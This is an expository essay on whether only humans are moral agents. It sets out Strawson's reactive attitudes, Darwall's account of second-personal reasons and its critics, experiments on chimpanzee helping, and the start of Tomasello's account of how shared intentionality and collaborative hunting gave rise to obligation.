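# Why Humans Are Moral Agents and Other Animals May Not Be: Darwall on Second-Personal Reasons and Tomasello on Shared Intentionality

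## What moral agency is and how species are compared

Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly and to answer to others for what one does. Ordinary adult humans have it, and many philosophers and psychologists think that no other animal does. Teamwork illustrates their view. If a person turns up late for a job that needs two people, the partner complains, and the latecomer apologises or offers an excuse. Some groups of chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, but Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, reports that the hunters do not call out a partner for performing poorly, and that the poor performer neither apologises nor makes excuses.

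Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has spent decades comparing children with great apes, concludes that the hunters use one another as "social tools" for their own ends. He also claims that they feel no guilt, which is harder to establish because nobody can observe guilt directly. That claim rests mainly on the absence of complaints and apologies, both of which are common in human teams. In a review of Tomasello's book *A Natural History of Human Morality*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch notes that football players owe it to each other to work hard, and that a player who doesn't try lets the team down.

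### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it is a moral agent. Most adults are both. A six-month-old infant who scratches her father's face has done nothing wrong, and he would be mistaken to demand an apology, but anyone who hits the infant wrongs her. Similarly, a dog that eats the neighbours' dinner has not wronged them, however furious they are, but most people would say that a neighbour who beats the dog for pleasure wrongs it.

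Philosophers disagree about whether a being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, sets out the two main positions, using "moral recipient" to mean moral patient. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that persons are the only agents and the only recipients. They think cruelty to a dog is bad because a person who grows used to it may go on to mistreat other people, but that nobody owes the dog anything for its own sake. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on welfare, count every being that can feel as a recipient. Haksar doubts that anything could be a moral agent without also being a recipient, unless "agent" is used in a weak sense that covers corporations and robots.

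The American philosopher Tom Regan rejected Kant's restriction without becoming a utilitarian. Regan (2004) argues in *The Case for Animal Rights* that any individual that perceives, remembers and wants things, and whose fate matters to it, has the same right to respectful treatment as a moral agent. He cautiously draws the line at mentally normal mammals of a year or more, which clearly includes adult chimpanzees and dogs, but leaves open that other animals qualify.

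Infants pose a problem for the Kantian side of this argument. If respect is due only to beings that can apply impartial principles to their decisions, then infants, like dogs, seem to be owed none, and hardly anyone accepts that about infants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the common view gives infants the highest moral status and most animals a lower one, and no theory has yet fully justified drawing the line there. For comparing species, it is enough that moral agency and moral status are distinct, so denying that chimpanzees are moral agents does not imply that people may treat them as they like.

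### Helping, sympathy and obligation

Discussions of whether animals are moral tend to conflate helping, sympathy and obligation. Suppose a man drops his shopping on the stairs and a neighbour picks it up. She has helped him, perhaps because she felt sorry for him, which is sympathy, or because she had promised to carry the bags, which makes it an obligation. Any of these can occur without the others. She might help in the hope of a tip, feel sorry and walk past, or keep her promise to a man she can't stand.

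Helping is the easiest to define by what an animal does. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, propose three conditions for comparing species: the act benefits another individual, the actor intends that benefit, and the actor could have done otherwise. They count an act whatever its motive, even if the helper expects a return. They avoid the word "altruism" because psychologists use it for concern for others' welfare, while biologists use it for acts that lower the actor's reproductive success, whatever the motive.

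Apes show behaviour that looks like sympathy. *Bonobos and chimpanzees overlap in sexual behaviour patterns during social tension* (2025) describes how, in both chimpanzees and the closely related bonobos, a bystander who took no part in a fight consoles an individual in distress with friendly, calming contact. Natural selection can favour such concern without any morality being involved. Tomasello (2018), in *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, points out that chimpanzees who back each other in contests for rank depend on each other, and that an animal has good reason to care what happens to those it depends on.

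In his 2020 account, Tomasello distinguishes obligation from motives such as sympathy in two ways. First, he describes most basic human motives as carrots and obligation as a stick ("I don't want to, but I have to"). Second, obligation has a social structure, in which one person typically has an obligation to another, often because of a promise or agreement. If he breaches it, the other person typically protests, and he apologizes, makes excuses or feels guilty. An onlooker can also judge that someone is obliged to do something when that person does not feel obliged. Nobody can have sympathy without feeling it, however, and failing to feel it does not in itself betray anyone. An ape could therefore be helpful and even tender-hearted without being obliged to anybody.

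### Strawson and the reactive attitudes

The most influential explanation of why complaints and apologies matter so much to responsibility comes from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). His topic was determinism, roughly the idea that earlier causes settle everything anyone does. Some philosophers thought that determinism, if true, would make blame unjustified. Others replied that blame would still be useful, since it steers people towards better behaviour. Strawson thought this appeal to usefulness left out something vital, which he looked for in ordinary dealings between people.

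Strawson observed that if someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt provokes resentment. People react to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show them, and Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. Resentment and gratitude respond to how others treat us, indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt and the sense of obligation are directed at our own conduct. All of them rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard. Strawson thought the three groups were so closely connected that we can barely imagine a person who had one and no trace of the others.

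Resentment can give way because the person who caused an injury has an excuse or because he is exempt. An excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", shows that the injury did not express ill will, and others may still demand regard from him. What later philosophers call an exemption applies when people say "he's only a child" or point to a severe mental illness. The demand for regard then lapses, at least in part, and others tend towards what Strawson named the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat, train or avoid the person. Strawson says that one can fight with or talk to a person one sees wholly in this way, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

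Many philosophers now tie responsibility to these attitudes because, on Strawson's account, making the moral demand is being prone to them. To regard someone as responsible is to be ready to resent or thank them and to expect an answer. This explains why blame feels like more than a tool for controlling behaviour, and why an excuse has to concern what the person knew or meant. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would also help explain what is special about persons, since only they could be proper targets of such attitudes. An owner who finds her shoes chewed may shout at the dog, but she then moves the shoes or trains the dog and doesn't expect it to explain itself.

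Strawson's argument does not settle the question about animals, however. He was writing about people, and he mostly gave examples of those who are exempt without working out which ability they lack. If humans withheld resentment from chimpanzees only because they had misjudged what chimpanzees understand, the practice would be a mistake, and describing it would not reveal the mistake. Children raise a further difficulty, because they become moral agents gradually, at no particular moment. Strawson describes young children as "not yet truly capable" of holding or being objects of the full range of attitudes, and their parents' treatment of them as a constantly shifting compromise between training and reproach.

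### Why apes are the comparison

Most of the observations and experiments bearing on the origins of human morality concern great apes, because chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) compared the full genomes of six ape species, and the University of Washington (2025), where many of the researchers work, dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Behaviour leaves few fossils, so researchers use chimpanzees and bonobos as stand-ins for the last common ancestor. If consoling occurs in humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, the simplest explanation is that the ancestor did it too. If only humans apologise, apologising probably arose on the human line.

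The inference is good but not conclusive. Chimpanzees have also had six million years to gain and lose abilities, and Tomasello calls his picture of the ancestor a "best guess". In addition, one group of animals does not always represent its species. *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos* (2024) reports that bonobos raised by their mothers consoled less as they grew older, whereas orphans consoled at a lower but steadier rate. Testing only orphans would therefore have given a different picture of bonobos.

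### Rich and lean readings

A harder problem is that the same behaviour can often be read in two ways. A rich reading attributes to the animal something like the understanding a human would have in its place, while a lean reading explains the behaviour by simpler means. In the monkey hunt, several chimpanzees close in from different sides, and one catches the prey. On a rich reading, they share a goal and have divided up the roles. Tomasello gave a lean reading in 2018. On his account, each chimpanzee blocks whichever escape route gives it the best chance of a catch, as he thinks lions and wolves do too, and the captor lets others grab at the carcass because it would probably lose the meat if it tried to fight them all off.

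Watching more hunts may not decide between these readings, since they lead us to expect much the same behavior. A control condition helps because it differs from the original situation in a single respect for which the readings lead to different predictions. Kopp and colleagues give the example of an ape in a tree that drops a piece of fruit, which another ape below eats. The fruit could be a gift, or the first ape could have dropped it by accident. If the dropping depends on who is below, accident becomes a poor explanation, and a study of gorillas found that it does depend on this.

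In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) used this method to compare 36 sanctuary chimpanzees with 36 children aged 18 months. In the chimpanzee version, a person the animal barely knew lost a stick, which was out of his reach but within the chimpanzee's. If chimpanzees hand things over only to get food, a reward should raise the rate of helping, whereas if they respond to what the person is trying to do, his reaching for the stick should raise it. The person therefore either reached for the stick or only looked at it, and either offered a piece of banana or offered nothing. Both chimpanzees and children helped more often when the person reached, and the reward made no difference. Of the 18 chimpanzees who saw the person reach, 12 helped at least once, as did 16 of the 18 children who saw it.

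The lean reading remained possible after a second experiment, in which the chimpanzees had to climb 2.5 metres to fetch the stick. They kept helping without any reward, but now they helped as often when the person did not reach for the stick as when he did. Warneken and colleagues suspect that the animals had already learnt that he wanted it. They also concede that the chimpanzees might have been rewarded in the past for handing objects to humans. Their third experiment therefore used a new task and a chimpanzee in need. One chimpanzee struggled to reach food through a door that a chain held shut, and another could release the chain from the next room. In the control condition the food lay behind a different door, so releasing the chain did not help. When it was useful, the helpers released the chain in 67% of the first two trials and 89% of the last two. In the control condition the rate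 fell from 56% to 39%.

Only nine animals took part in this third experiment, and in nearly half of the control trials the other chimpanzee went to the chained door anyway, which blurs the contrast. Still, the result fits a later one from *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, in which Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths and gave each the tool that the other needed. Earlier experiments in which chimpanzees could deliver food to another had found no concern for the recipient. Warneken and colleagues think that those animals were too busy getting food for themselves and that the recipients gave no sign of needing help. Failures, too, have a rich and a lean reading, since the test may have given the animal no occasion to show the ability, or the animal may lack it.

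So chimpanzees help, at least sometimes, for no immediate reward. None of these experiments could show an obligation, because nobody had agreed to anything or had a claim on the stick. Testing for obligation requires a control that separates owing help from wanting to give it. Tomasello describes such an experiment with young children who had agreed to do a task together. The children protested when a partner who knew his part failed to play it, but not when the partner failed out of ignorance. Extra fondness for the partner would hardly explain the protest, and ignorance is among the excuses Strawson listed.

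Helping and consoling, then, are unlikely to mark a sharp boundary between humans and other apes. Humans may differ from apes only in degree, with apes having weaker or patchier versions of everything that goes into moral agency, or they may differ in kind, having some ability that apes lack altogether and without which nobody can owe anybody anything. Children's gradual development does not settle the question, since an ability that develops in small steps can still make a difference in kind. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's candidate for such an ability is second-personal competence, the ability to make demands on others, recognise legitimate ones and hold oneself to them. Tomasello proposes an earlier ability, shared intentionality, which is the ability to act with others as a "we" with common goals and attention.

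## Darwall's account of moral agents as beings who answer to one another

Darwall set out his account in the 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* and has defended it in essays since. He holds that a moral obligation is more than even a very good reason to do something, because others may demand that you meet it, and you must answer to them if you don't. On this account, a moral agent is someone who can make such demands and answer them. The term "second-personal" comes from grammar, because a demand is addressed to a "you".

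### Two reasons to get off a foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving a man who is standing on your foot a reason to move. One is to get him to notice your pain and want it to stop. He would then see the pain as a bad thing that there is reason to end, and anyone else who could end it has the same reason. A wince or a whimper would be enough, and he would take nothing on your authority.

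Or you could demand that he move. You might do this as the person whose foot it is, as a member of a community whose members expect one another to keep off each other's feet, or as both. If he accepts your demand as valid, he accepts that you had the authority to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Your demand gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason to move, one that exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act and to hold him to it.

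Your pain and your demand usually give the man reason to do the same thing, so *Second-Personal Approaches to Moral Obligation* (Schaab, 2023) separates the two reasons with two variations on the case. In the first, the man would somehow reduce the number of painful foot-treadings in the world by leaving his foot on yours. If only pain counted, he should leave it there, but he still has an obligation to you to move it. In the second, a bystander shoves his foot aside. Your pain stops, but the man has not done what he had to do, and you can still expect an apology.

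Darwall also imagines a man who scrupulously avoids treading on people's feet. The man gives this rule more weight than any other reason he has, but denies that he answers to anyone, even God, for keeping it. Darwall finds his position consistent, but thinks the man cannot regard himself as morally obligated and does not respect other people as persons, because he recognises no claim they could make on him. His rule is like a rule of logic. You ought not to contradict what follows from things you know, but strangers normally have no standing to demand that you reason well. Perfect obedience to a rule is therefore not enough for obligation in Darwall's sense, and this would also apply to an animal that never broke the rules of its group.

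### Four concepts in a circle

Darwall defines four concepts in terms of one another. Applied to the foot, they come out as follows:

- You have practical authority over the man if he has a second-personal reason to comply with your valid demands and is responsible to you for complying.
- He is responsible to you if you have the authority to make some valid demand of him, which gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
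- Your demand is valid if it lies within your authority over him, so that he has a second-personal reason to meet it and some responsibility to you for doing so.
- His reason is second-personal if it consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone who has practical authority over him and to whom he is accountable for complying.

Darwall concludes that premises that use none of the four concepts cannot entail a conclusion that uses one. The world might be better if the man moved, and scolding him might make him more careful in future, but neither fact gives you the standing to demand anything. This extends Strawson's claim that the usefulness of blame is the wrong sort of reason for holding people responsible. Darwall does not think this refutes utilitarianism, but he thinks utilitarians must start from some assumption about what people may claim from one another.

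Defining concepts through one another does not prove that anything fits the definitions. One could define "witch", "spell" and "coven" this way even if there were no witches. Darwall accepts this, and says that a sceptic can agree with his analysis of moral obligation and still deny that anyone has genuine reason to do what morality demands.

### From demands to competence

Darwall's argument about moral agents starts from the difference between a demand and a threat. A robber with a gun needs only to think that his victim is afraid of dying. In Darwall's example of a demand, a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. She means the order itself to be his reason, whether or not he could escape punishment, so she must suppose that he can recognise her authority and act on it. If he refuses without an excuse, she will blame him. Blaming him expresses displeasure, but it also implies that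 he is at fault and should be able to see it himself. She therefore supposes that he could make the same demand of himself.

You can advise a man to take his medicine, and simply tell him to trust you, even if he will never understand why he should. He has good reason to take it if it would do him good, whether or not he can grasp that. But it makes no sense to hold him responsible for ignoring a reason that he could not appreciate even after you had pointed it out. Every demand therefore presupposes that the person it addresses has what Darwall calls second-personal competence.

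He calls this step Pufendorf's point, after Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who traced moral obligation to the commands of God. Pufendorf saw that God's commands could oblige only people who could recognise God's right to command and hold themselves to account for disobeying, not people who merely feared punishment. According to Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Darwall thinks that Pufendorf conceded more than he intended. If people can hold themselves to God's legitimate commands, they have authority over themselves, and in the end over one another.

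Darwall moves from competence to equality with what he calls Fichte's point. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant, held that a person becomes aware of her own freedom only when someone else summons her and treats her as free. Darwall takes from him the idea that anyone who addresses a demand to another presupposes an authority that both share as free and rational beings. Suppose the private is about to disobey, and the sergeant reminds him that she can put him in detention. She must distinguish her warning from the same threat made by someone with no right to command him, which would violate his standing. Even an order from a superior therefore presupposes the subordinate's standing. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, lists the conditions for such demands as authority on both sides, the competence to respond and the accountability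 that results.

Darwall calls this view morality as equal accountability. Everyone with second-personal competence belongs to the moral community, and its members may make demands of one another as equals. Competence thus appears both necessary and sufficient for having moral obligations. In a 2018 article on Tomasello's work, Darwall says more exactly that competence is necessary for having moral obligations and sufficient for having the authority to hold others to theirs. He does not claim that this authority requires competence, so a being could in principle have claims on others without owing them anything.

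Darwall's account implies that infants and pets have no obligations. A dog that eats the neighbours' dinner may cower when they shout, and with training it may leave the table alone, but it cannot recognise a demand as legitimate and then make that demand of itself. An infant cannot do this either until she is older. Whether a chimpanzee can is an empirical question that Darwall's argument cannot answer, but the argument implies that researchers would need to test whether the animal can accept a complaint as justified, as opposed to fearing whoever complains.

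### Wronging someone and doing wrong

If you promise a friend to help her move house and then stay in bed, you have done something wrong, and you have also wronged her. She could have released you from the promise. She can insist on an apology, and she can forgive you, which the neighbours cannot do on her behalf. Your obligation was directed, meaning that you owed it to her in particular. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, contrasts this with what he calls an obligation "period", which you have whenever it would be wrong not to do something, whether or not you owe it to anyone. As possible examples, he gives obligations not to foul the environment and not to destroy beauty wantonly.

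Each kind of obligation goes with its own kind of authority. Your friend has individual authority, which she may use or not as she pleases, and its natural expression is resentment. Everyone, including the two of you, has representative authority, as a member of the moral community, to blame you. Darwall compares this with the law, where an injured person decides whether to sue for compensation but not whether the state prosecutes. An apology belongs with individual authority because it has to be addressed to someone who can accept or refuse it, so a sincere admission of guilt that the victim finds in the wrongdoer's diary is not an apology.

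Darwall argues that, other things being equal, anyone who has a moral obligation to someone also has a moral obligation period. Suppose political opponents of Robert Mugabe, the former president of Zimbabwe, complain to him about the beatings he arranged. He could listen, and even tolerate their anger, without accepting their complaint. To accept it, he would have to think their resentment justified, and that means feeling guilty. Guilt involves blaming himself from a point of view anyone could share, so he would be admitting that he had done wrong, period, as well as that he had wronged them.

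The example comes from R. Jay Wallace, who thinks that directed obligations are the more basic kind. Wallace says that when an outsider is indignant at Mugabe, any authority involved belongs to the victims. Darwall replies that an outsider without authority could only inform Mugabe of a moral standard or put naked pressure on him, and blame seems to be neither. Schaab reports that Darwall also argues that if a woman owes incompatible things to two people, neither directed obligation settles what she should do, and she has to ask what she is obligated to do, all things considered.

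This is a strict standard for what counts as a claim. Friedrich Nietzsche described creditors who take out their anger on debtors who fail to pay. Darwall denies that such retaliation is resentment in his sense, because it does not call on the debtor to recognise anything. If he is right, an animal that hits back at another that hurt it has not yet made a claim against that animal.

### Does a demand commit you to equality?

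Several critics doubt that the argument establishes equal accountability. Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, endorses the philosopher Gary Watson's objection that Darwall's premises do not entail this conclusion. Even if the sergeant must think the private capable of holding himself to her orders, this gives him authority over himself where push-ups are concerned, but no right to demand anything of her. It also has no bearing on civilians. Similarly, an absolute monarch might believe that his subjects sincerely recognise his right to rule, feel guilty when they disobey, and have no claims on him. He does not seem to contradict himself by giving them orders.

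Darwall's best answer is the reminder about detention. The sergeant must admit that the same threat would be illegitimate without her authority, so she grants the private a claim against being bullied. According to Darwall, he has this claim as a free and rational being, not as a soldier. This rules out the idea that anything may be done to someone who receives an order. But the monarch can accept that a stranger may not threaten his subjects and explain this by saying that only he has the right to threaten them. To refute him, Darwall needs the further premise that the limit comes from the subjects' competence, and it is hard to see why anyone must accept that premise just to give an order.

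The argument therefore supports competence as a condition of being answerable better than it supports equality. The monarch, too, needs subjects who can recognise his authority, and he would be confused if he blamed his horse for treason. Competence matters more than equality to the question of whether other animals are moral agents.

### Does the account explain moral authority or assume it?

People had an obligation not to enslave others long before anyone demanded that they stop. Wallace and the philosopher Ariel Zylberman object that Darwall makes obligations depend on demands, when demands seem to be justified by obligations that already exist. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, replies that they misread Darwall, who grounds obligations in what people can legitimately demand, whether or not they actually demand it. In Darwall's 2006 book, a demand is legitimate when it follows from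 principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The moral community that makes these demands is an ideal, not any actual population. This is why, in Stern's examples, slave owners had an obligation not to own slaves whatever their society thought, and Germans had no obligation to persecute Jews.

The reply raises the opposite worry, that the principles alone create the obligations and the demands add nothing. Stern asks whether an ideal demand can create an actual obligation any more than a hypothetical contract can bind someone who never signed it. In *Rights and the second-person standpoint*, the philosopher Kelly Heuer argues that Darwall faces a dilemma. He claims both that a demand gives people a reason they would not otherwise have had, as the sergeant's order does, and that all moral obligation works this way. Heuer argues that he cannot hold both claims, and that neither the ideal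 community nor directed obligation solves the problem.

Schaab proposes a solution by comparing the principles to the rules of chess. Under those rules, pushing a rook diagonally is no move at all, rather than a bad one. Perhaps the principles similarly settle what counts as one person's demand on another, and so are part of the practice rather than prior to it. The comparison helps, but people can decline to play chess, and nobody thinks they can decline morality. Darwall knows he still has to show that making and answering demands is neither optional nor an illusion. His main argument for this in the 2006 book is that second-personal reasons are no more doubtful than other kinds of reasons, which is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts both.

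Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, finds a similar gap in Darwall's use of an example from Kant. A prince orders a man, on pain of death, to give false testimony against someone honourable. Darwall says that the man is accountable for refusing, so the moral community may demand that he refuse. Pauer-Studer objects that the community may demand this only if the man ought to refuse, which Darwall assumes. Kant's own test, whether everyone could act on the same principle, would settle whether he ought to, but one person can apply that test alone.

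She seems to be right about this example. Darwall explains what moral authority is and what a person must be able to do to answer to it, but he does much less to explain why people have it. Lerm goes further and concludes that he gives no good grounds for believing in second-personal reasons.

### Duties that nobody may enforce

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, if not by law then by other people's opinion, and if not by opinion then by conscience. He added that others may exact a duty from someone "as one exacts a debt". Darwall builds on this idea, which Lerm calls Mill's point. In *What Are Moral Reasons?*, Darwall (2017) states it as something like a definition: an act is wrong if and only if it would be blameworthy to do it without an adequate excuse.

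Darwall's main argument for linking wrongness to blame is that people can agree about what the moral reasons favor and still disagree about what is wrong. Suppose two people agree that it would be morally best for a woman to make an enormous sacrifice for strangers, but one thinks it would be wrong for her to refuse and the other thinks the sacrifice goes beyond her duty. Since they agree about the reasons, Darwall says, they must disagree about whether others could justifiably blame her. Similarly, one can think less of Gauguin for leaving his family to paint in Tahiti without thinking he was blameworthy.

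Some duties, however, seem to be ones that nobody is entitled to demand. A man may have a duty to visit his lonely mother, but neighbours who insisted on it would be meddling, and she might not want a visit that she had to demand. In his 2013 essay, Darwall considers the similar case of gratitude. He admits that it sounds strained to say that a benefactor has a right to gratitude, but suggests that she may at least take ingratitude personally. He also distinguishes the authority to blame someone from the standing to tell him so, which outsiders such as the neighbours may lack.

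Conscience raises another objection. If a man's own reproaches are enough to make his neglect wrong, no second person seems to be involved. Lerm thinks that self-blame and the blame of onlookers are among the things Darwall's theory explains badly. Darwall replies that "second person" does not mean "second party". A man who feels guilty makes a demand of himself, and he makes it as any member of the moral community could. This answer makes the connection between obligation and other people weaker than the foot example suggested, but it meets the objection. A counterexample would have to be a duty that someone could neglect without excuse and still have no reason to feel guilty, and it is hard to think of one.

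Stern's objection is harder to meet. He adds a passer-by who sees that the man will not get off your foot, that you are in agony, and that he could easily help. Stern argues that the passer-by is obligated to help and that your pain is the reason. But on Darwall's account, pain is not a second-personal reason. Darwall could answer that you would rightly resent a passer-by who walked on, and that you therefore have the authority to demand his help. Stern agrees that the passer-by would wrong you, but thinks that the wrong itself may create the obligation and that your authority to complain may follow from it. The passer-by might help because he sees that not helping would wrong you, without thinking of any demand.

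If Stern is right, a being could have obligations without understanding demands. That would not make every sympathetic animal a moral agent, because Stern's passer-by sees that he would wrong you by walking on, as well as that you are in pain. Schaab argues that philosophers who start from wrongs have not explained why wronging someone is forbidden rather than just bad, or why it makes the wrongdoer answerable to others. The dispute leaves open whether the wrong or the authority to object to it comes first.

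### Beings that cannot make claims

A dog cannot demand that its owner stop beating it. In the 2006 book, Darwall suggests that the moral community can speak for such beings, as Dr Seuss's Lorax speaks for the trees. Stern finds this needlessly complicated. He thinks his dog's suffering can be enough to oblige him to take it to the vet, and he objects that on Darwall's view people strictly have no obligations to animals, only obligations concerning them.

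Darwall's later essays leave more room for obligations to other animals. In 2013 he wrote that nothing in the concept of a directed obligation restricts it to those who owe something in return, so people might have such obligations to very young children or other animals, though he set these cases aside. The note in his 2018 article is consistent with this view, since it makes competence a condition of owing things to others but not of having authority over them.

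Darwall still has to explain how a dog can have an authority that it will never be able to use. This individual authority consists of the powers to consent, insist, release and forgive. Parents can exercise some of these powers for an infant, who will one day take them over, but a dog never will. Either a dog can have this authority because humans act as its trustees, or humans have "obligations period" about the treatment of dogs, which they owe to no dog in particular. In both cases, someone who beats a dog for pleasure does wrong, and anyone may blame him for it. It remains in doubt whether he also wrongs the dog, that is, whether dogs are moral patients.

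### An analysis of concepts

Darwall's account is a conceptual analysis of what people commit themselves to when they make demands, not a history of how their ancestors came to make them. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) describe his project as analytical and take it as the starting point for a naturalistic study of moral psychology. A conceptual analysis of promising can show that a person who promises must be able to bind herself, but not when anybody first made a promise. Similarly, Darwall's argument cannot show that apes lack second-personal competence, or that humans acquired it all at once.

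In a note to the 2013 essay, Darwall agrees with the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Henry Sidgwick that the idea of morality as a set of distinctively moral obligations is modern, and that Plato and Aristotle did not have it. Yet the Greeks made promises, complained when others broke them and apologised. If Darwall is right that the idea is modern, the ability to make and answer demands must be far older than the concept of equal accountability he uses to analyse it, and people could have had that ability while answering only to their superiors, kin or partners.

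## Tomasello's account of how acting together produced obligation

Tomasello accepts most of Darwall's description and tries to supply the history it leaves out. He asks three questions that he thinks Darwall leaves open. Why do humans care when others blame them, while other animals apparently don't? Where does second-personal competence come from, if infants and pets lack it? And when someone accepts a complaint as legitimate, by apologising or feeling guilty, what has she understood?

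Tomasello argues that obligation grew out of collaboration, as humans came to depend on one another for food, learned to act as a "we", and accepted that a partner may object when they let the "we" down. In his view, people care about blame because it threatens their standing in partnerships they need. They become able to make and answer demands by taking part in these partnerships, and they see a complaint as legitimate when it appeals to standards they share with the person complaining.

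### Running to a shelter

The American philosopher John Searle illustrated what it takes to act as a "we" with two cases. In the first, people sitting around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. In the second, the same people make the same movements as dancers, in a piece designed for that park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that each person intends to run to the shelter in both cases, but a dancer has this intention only because of another one, which she might express as "we are performing this part of the piece". The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses the example to argue that collective intentional behaviour is more than the sum of what individuals intentionally do.

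Searle thought that nobody could construct this "we-intention" out of ordinary individual intentions. He imagined business school graduates who have learnt from Adam Smith that people help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by looking after himself and believes that the others intend the same, yet they are not helping humanity together.

Tomasello (2018), in *Response to commentators*, retells the park story with people who have agreed to meet in the shelter at exactly twelve o'clock. An onlooker would see no difference between them and people who just want to stay dry, but if one of them were missing, the others would wonder where that person was. Tomasello is replying to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who sees something like a "collective mind" in the way chimpanzees hunt and patrol their borders. Several chimpanzees converging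 on a monkey may all have the same goal without sharing one. To tell whether they share a goal, researchers have to let one individual reach her own goal before the others reach theirs. In one such test, Tomasello reports, chimpanzees who got their own reward early forgot about their partner.

Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, divides the ability to act as a "we" into several parts. Two people carrying a table downstairs would show all of them:

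- A joint goal: each has the goal that they carry the table down together, and both know that they share it.
- Joint attention: both attend to what matters for the goal, such as the bend in the stairs, and each sees it from a different end of the table.
- Individual roles: one walks backwards while the other steers, and each has to fit in with what the other does.
- Common ground: there are things that both know they both know, such as that the table won't go through the door upright, so neither has to mention them.

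The pair therefore act as one agent while remaining two people with different roles and perspectives. Tomasello's term "shared intentionality" covers two forms of this ability. Joint intentionality links partners in a particular activity, and collective intentionality links the members of a whole cultural group, most of whom may never meet, through common norms and institutions.

### Painting a house and going for a walk

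Tomasello borrows from two philosophers, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert, who disagree about whether people who act together thereby owe each other anything. Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary planning. You and I share an intention to paint a house if each of us intends that we paint it, each intends that we do so because of both our intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between us. If I plan to paint the whole house green and you plan to paint it purple, we do not yet share an intention. None of Bratman's conditions includes an obligation. In his example, a child can work out that she has to give an adult the ball in order to play with him, without thinking that she owes it to him.

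In Gilbert's example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and he strides ahead so fast that she can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger on the same path is not. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which takes effect when both openly show they are ready for it, and which neither can cancel alone. Tomasello adopts the idea, using "joint commitment" to mean an agreement to do something together that entitles each partner to object if the other drops out. Saying "Want to?" and "Sure" is enough to make one.

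Bratman replies to Gilbert with the case of a pillager and a plunderer who raid a village together. The plunderer searches lazily for loot, but Bratman thinks the pillager has no right to hold him to account, since nobody can be obliged to do his part in a raid. Gilbert thinks the plunderer does owe it to the pillager to search harder, though the obligation is not a moral one. Tomasello finds it "simply baffling" that she denies joint commitments are moral. If I invite you to rely on me and then let you down, he argues, I harm you, and nothing is more central to morality than harm. This shows that breaking a joint commitment is often morally wrong. Gilbert can accept that and still say that it is wrong because of the harm, and that Sue could rebuke Jack even if he had done her no harm.

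Tomasello's history has to explain how Bratman's kind of collaboration, which involves no obligation, led to Gilbert's, which does. Critics think that he either fails to explain this or assumes the obligation at the start. He answers that commitments come in degrees. If thirty people are coming to a party and you hardly know the host, staying home breaks only a slight commitment. Two partners who both see that a job needs both of them are already slightly committed, even if neither has spoken. Saying "OK" commits them further, because it rules out the excuse "I didn't know you were counting on me".

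Another difficulty is how much thinking all this requires. Bratman's conditions require each partner to have intentions about the other's intentions. The philosopher Ladislav Koreň, in *Joint Intentionality*, points out that Tomasello denies that toddlers and early humans fully understood beliefs, including that a belief can be false. If so, Koreň argues, they probably did not fully understand intentions or knowledge either. He prefers the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's less demanding notion of a shared goal, which requires only that each partner acts towards the same outcome, expects the others to do so, and expects the outcome to come from what they all do. This seems to describe the earliest human teamwork better, but it makes Tomasello's contrast with apes harder to maintain, because chimpanzees closing in on a monkey might well meet these conditions.

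### An antelope hunt

Tomasello begins with a common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees that cared about its kin and friends and valued friends mostly as allies in fights. In his timeline, the genus *Homo* appeared about two million years ago. Soon afterwards the climate became cooler and drier, and ground-living monkeys such as baboons multiplied and outcompeted early humans for many foods. Humans may have scavenged carcasses for a time. Then, about 400,000 years ago, some humans (his best guess is *Homo heidelbergensis*) began to get most of their food by working together. A chimpanzee that does not join a monkey hunt can find fruit instead, but these humans had no such alternative.

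In Tomasello's example, two people hunt antelope together, one chasing and the other spearing. Suppose the chaser drives the animal towards where her partner is waiting.

Tomasello's account begins with dependence. If the chaser is ill, the spearer goes hungry too, so natural selection favours those who look after their partners. Sympathy, which apes have for kin and friends, now extends to anyone a person might hunt with. The size of the prey probably helped. The primatologists Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart pointed out to Tomasello that one chimpanzee can eat a whole monkey, whereas no single human could finish a large animal before it went bad. A hunter therefore loses little by sharing it, and Tomasello agrees that this could have mattered a great deal.

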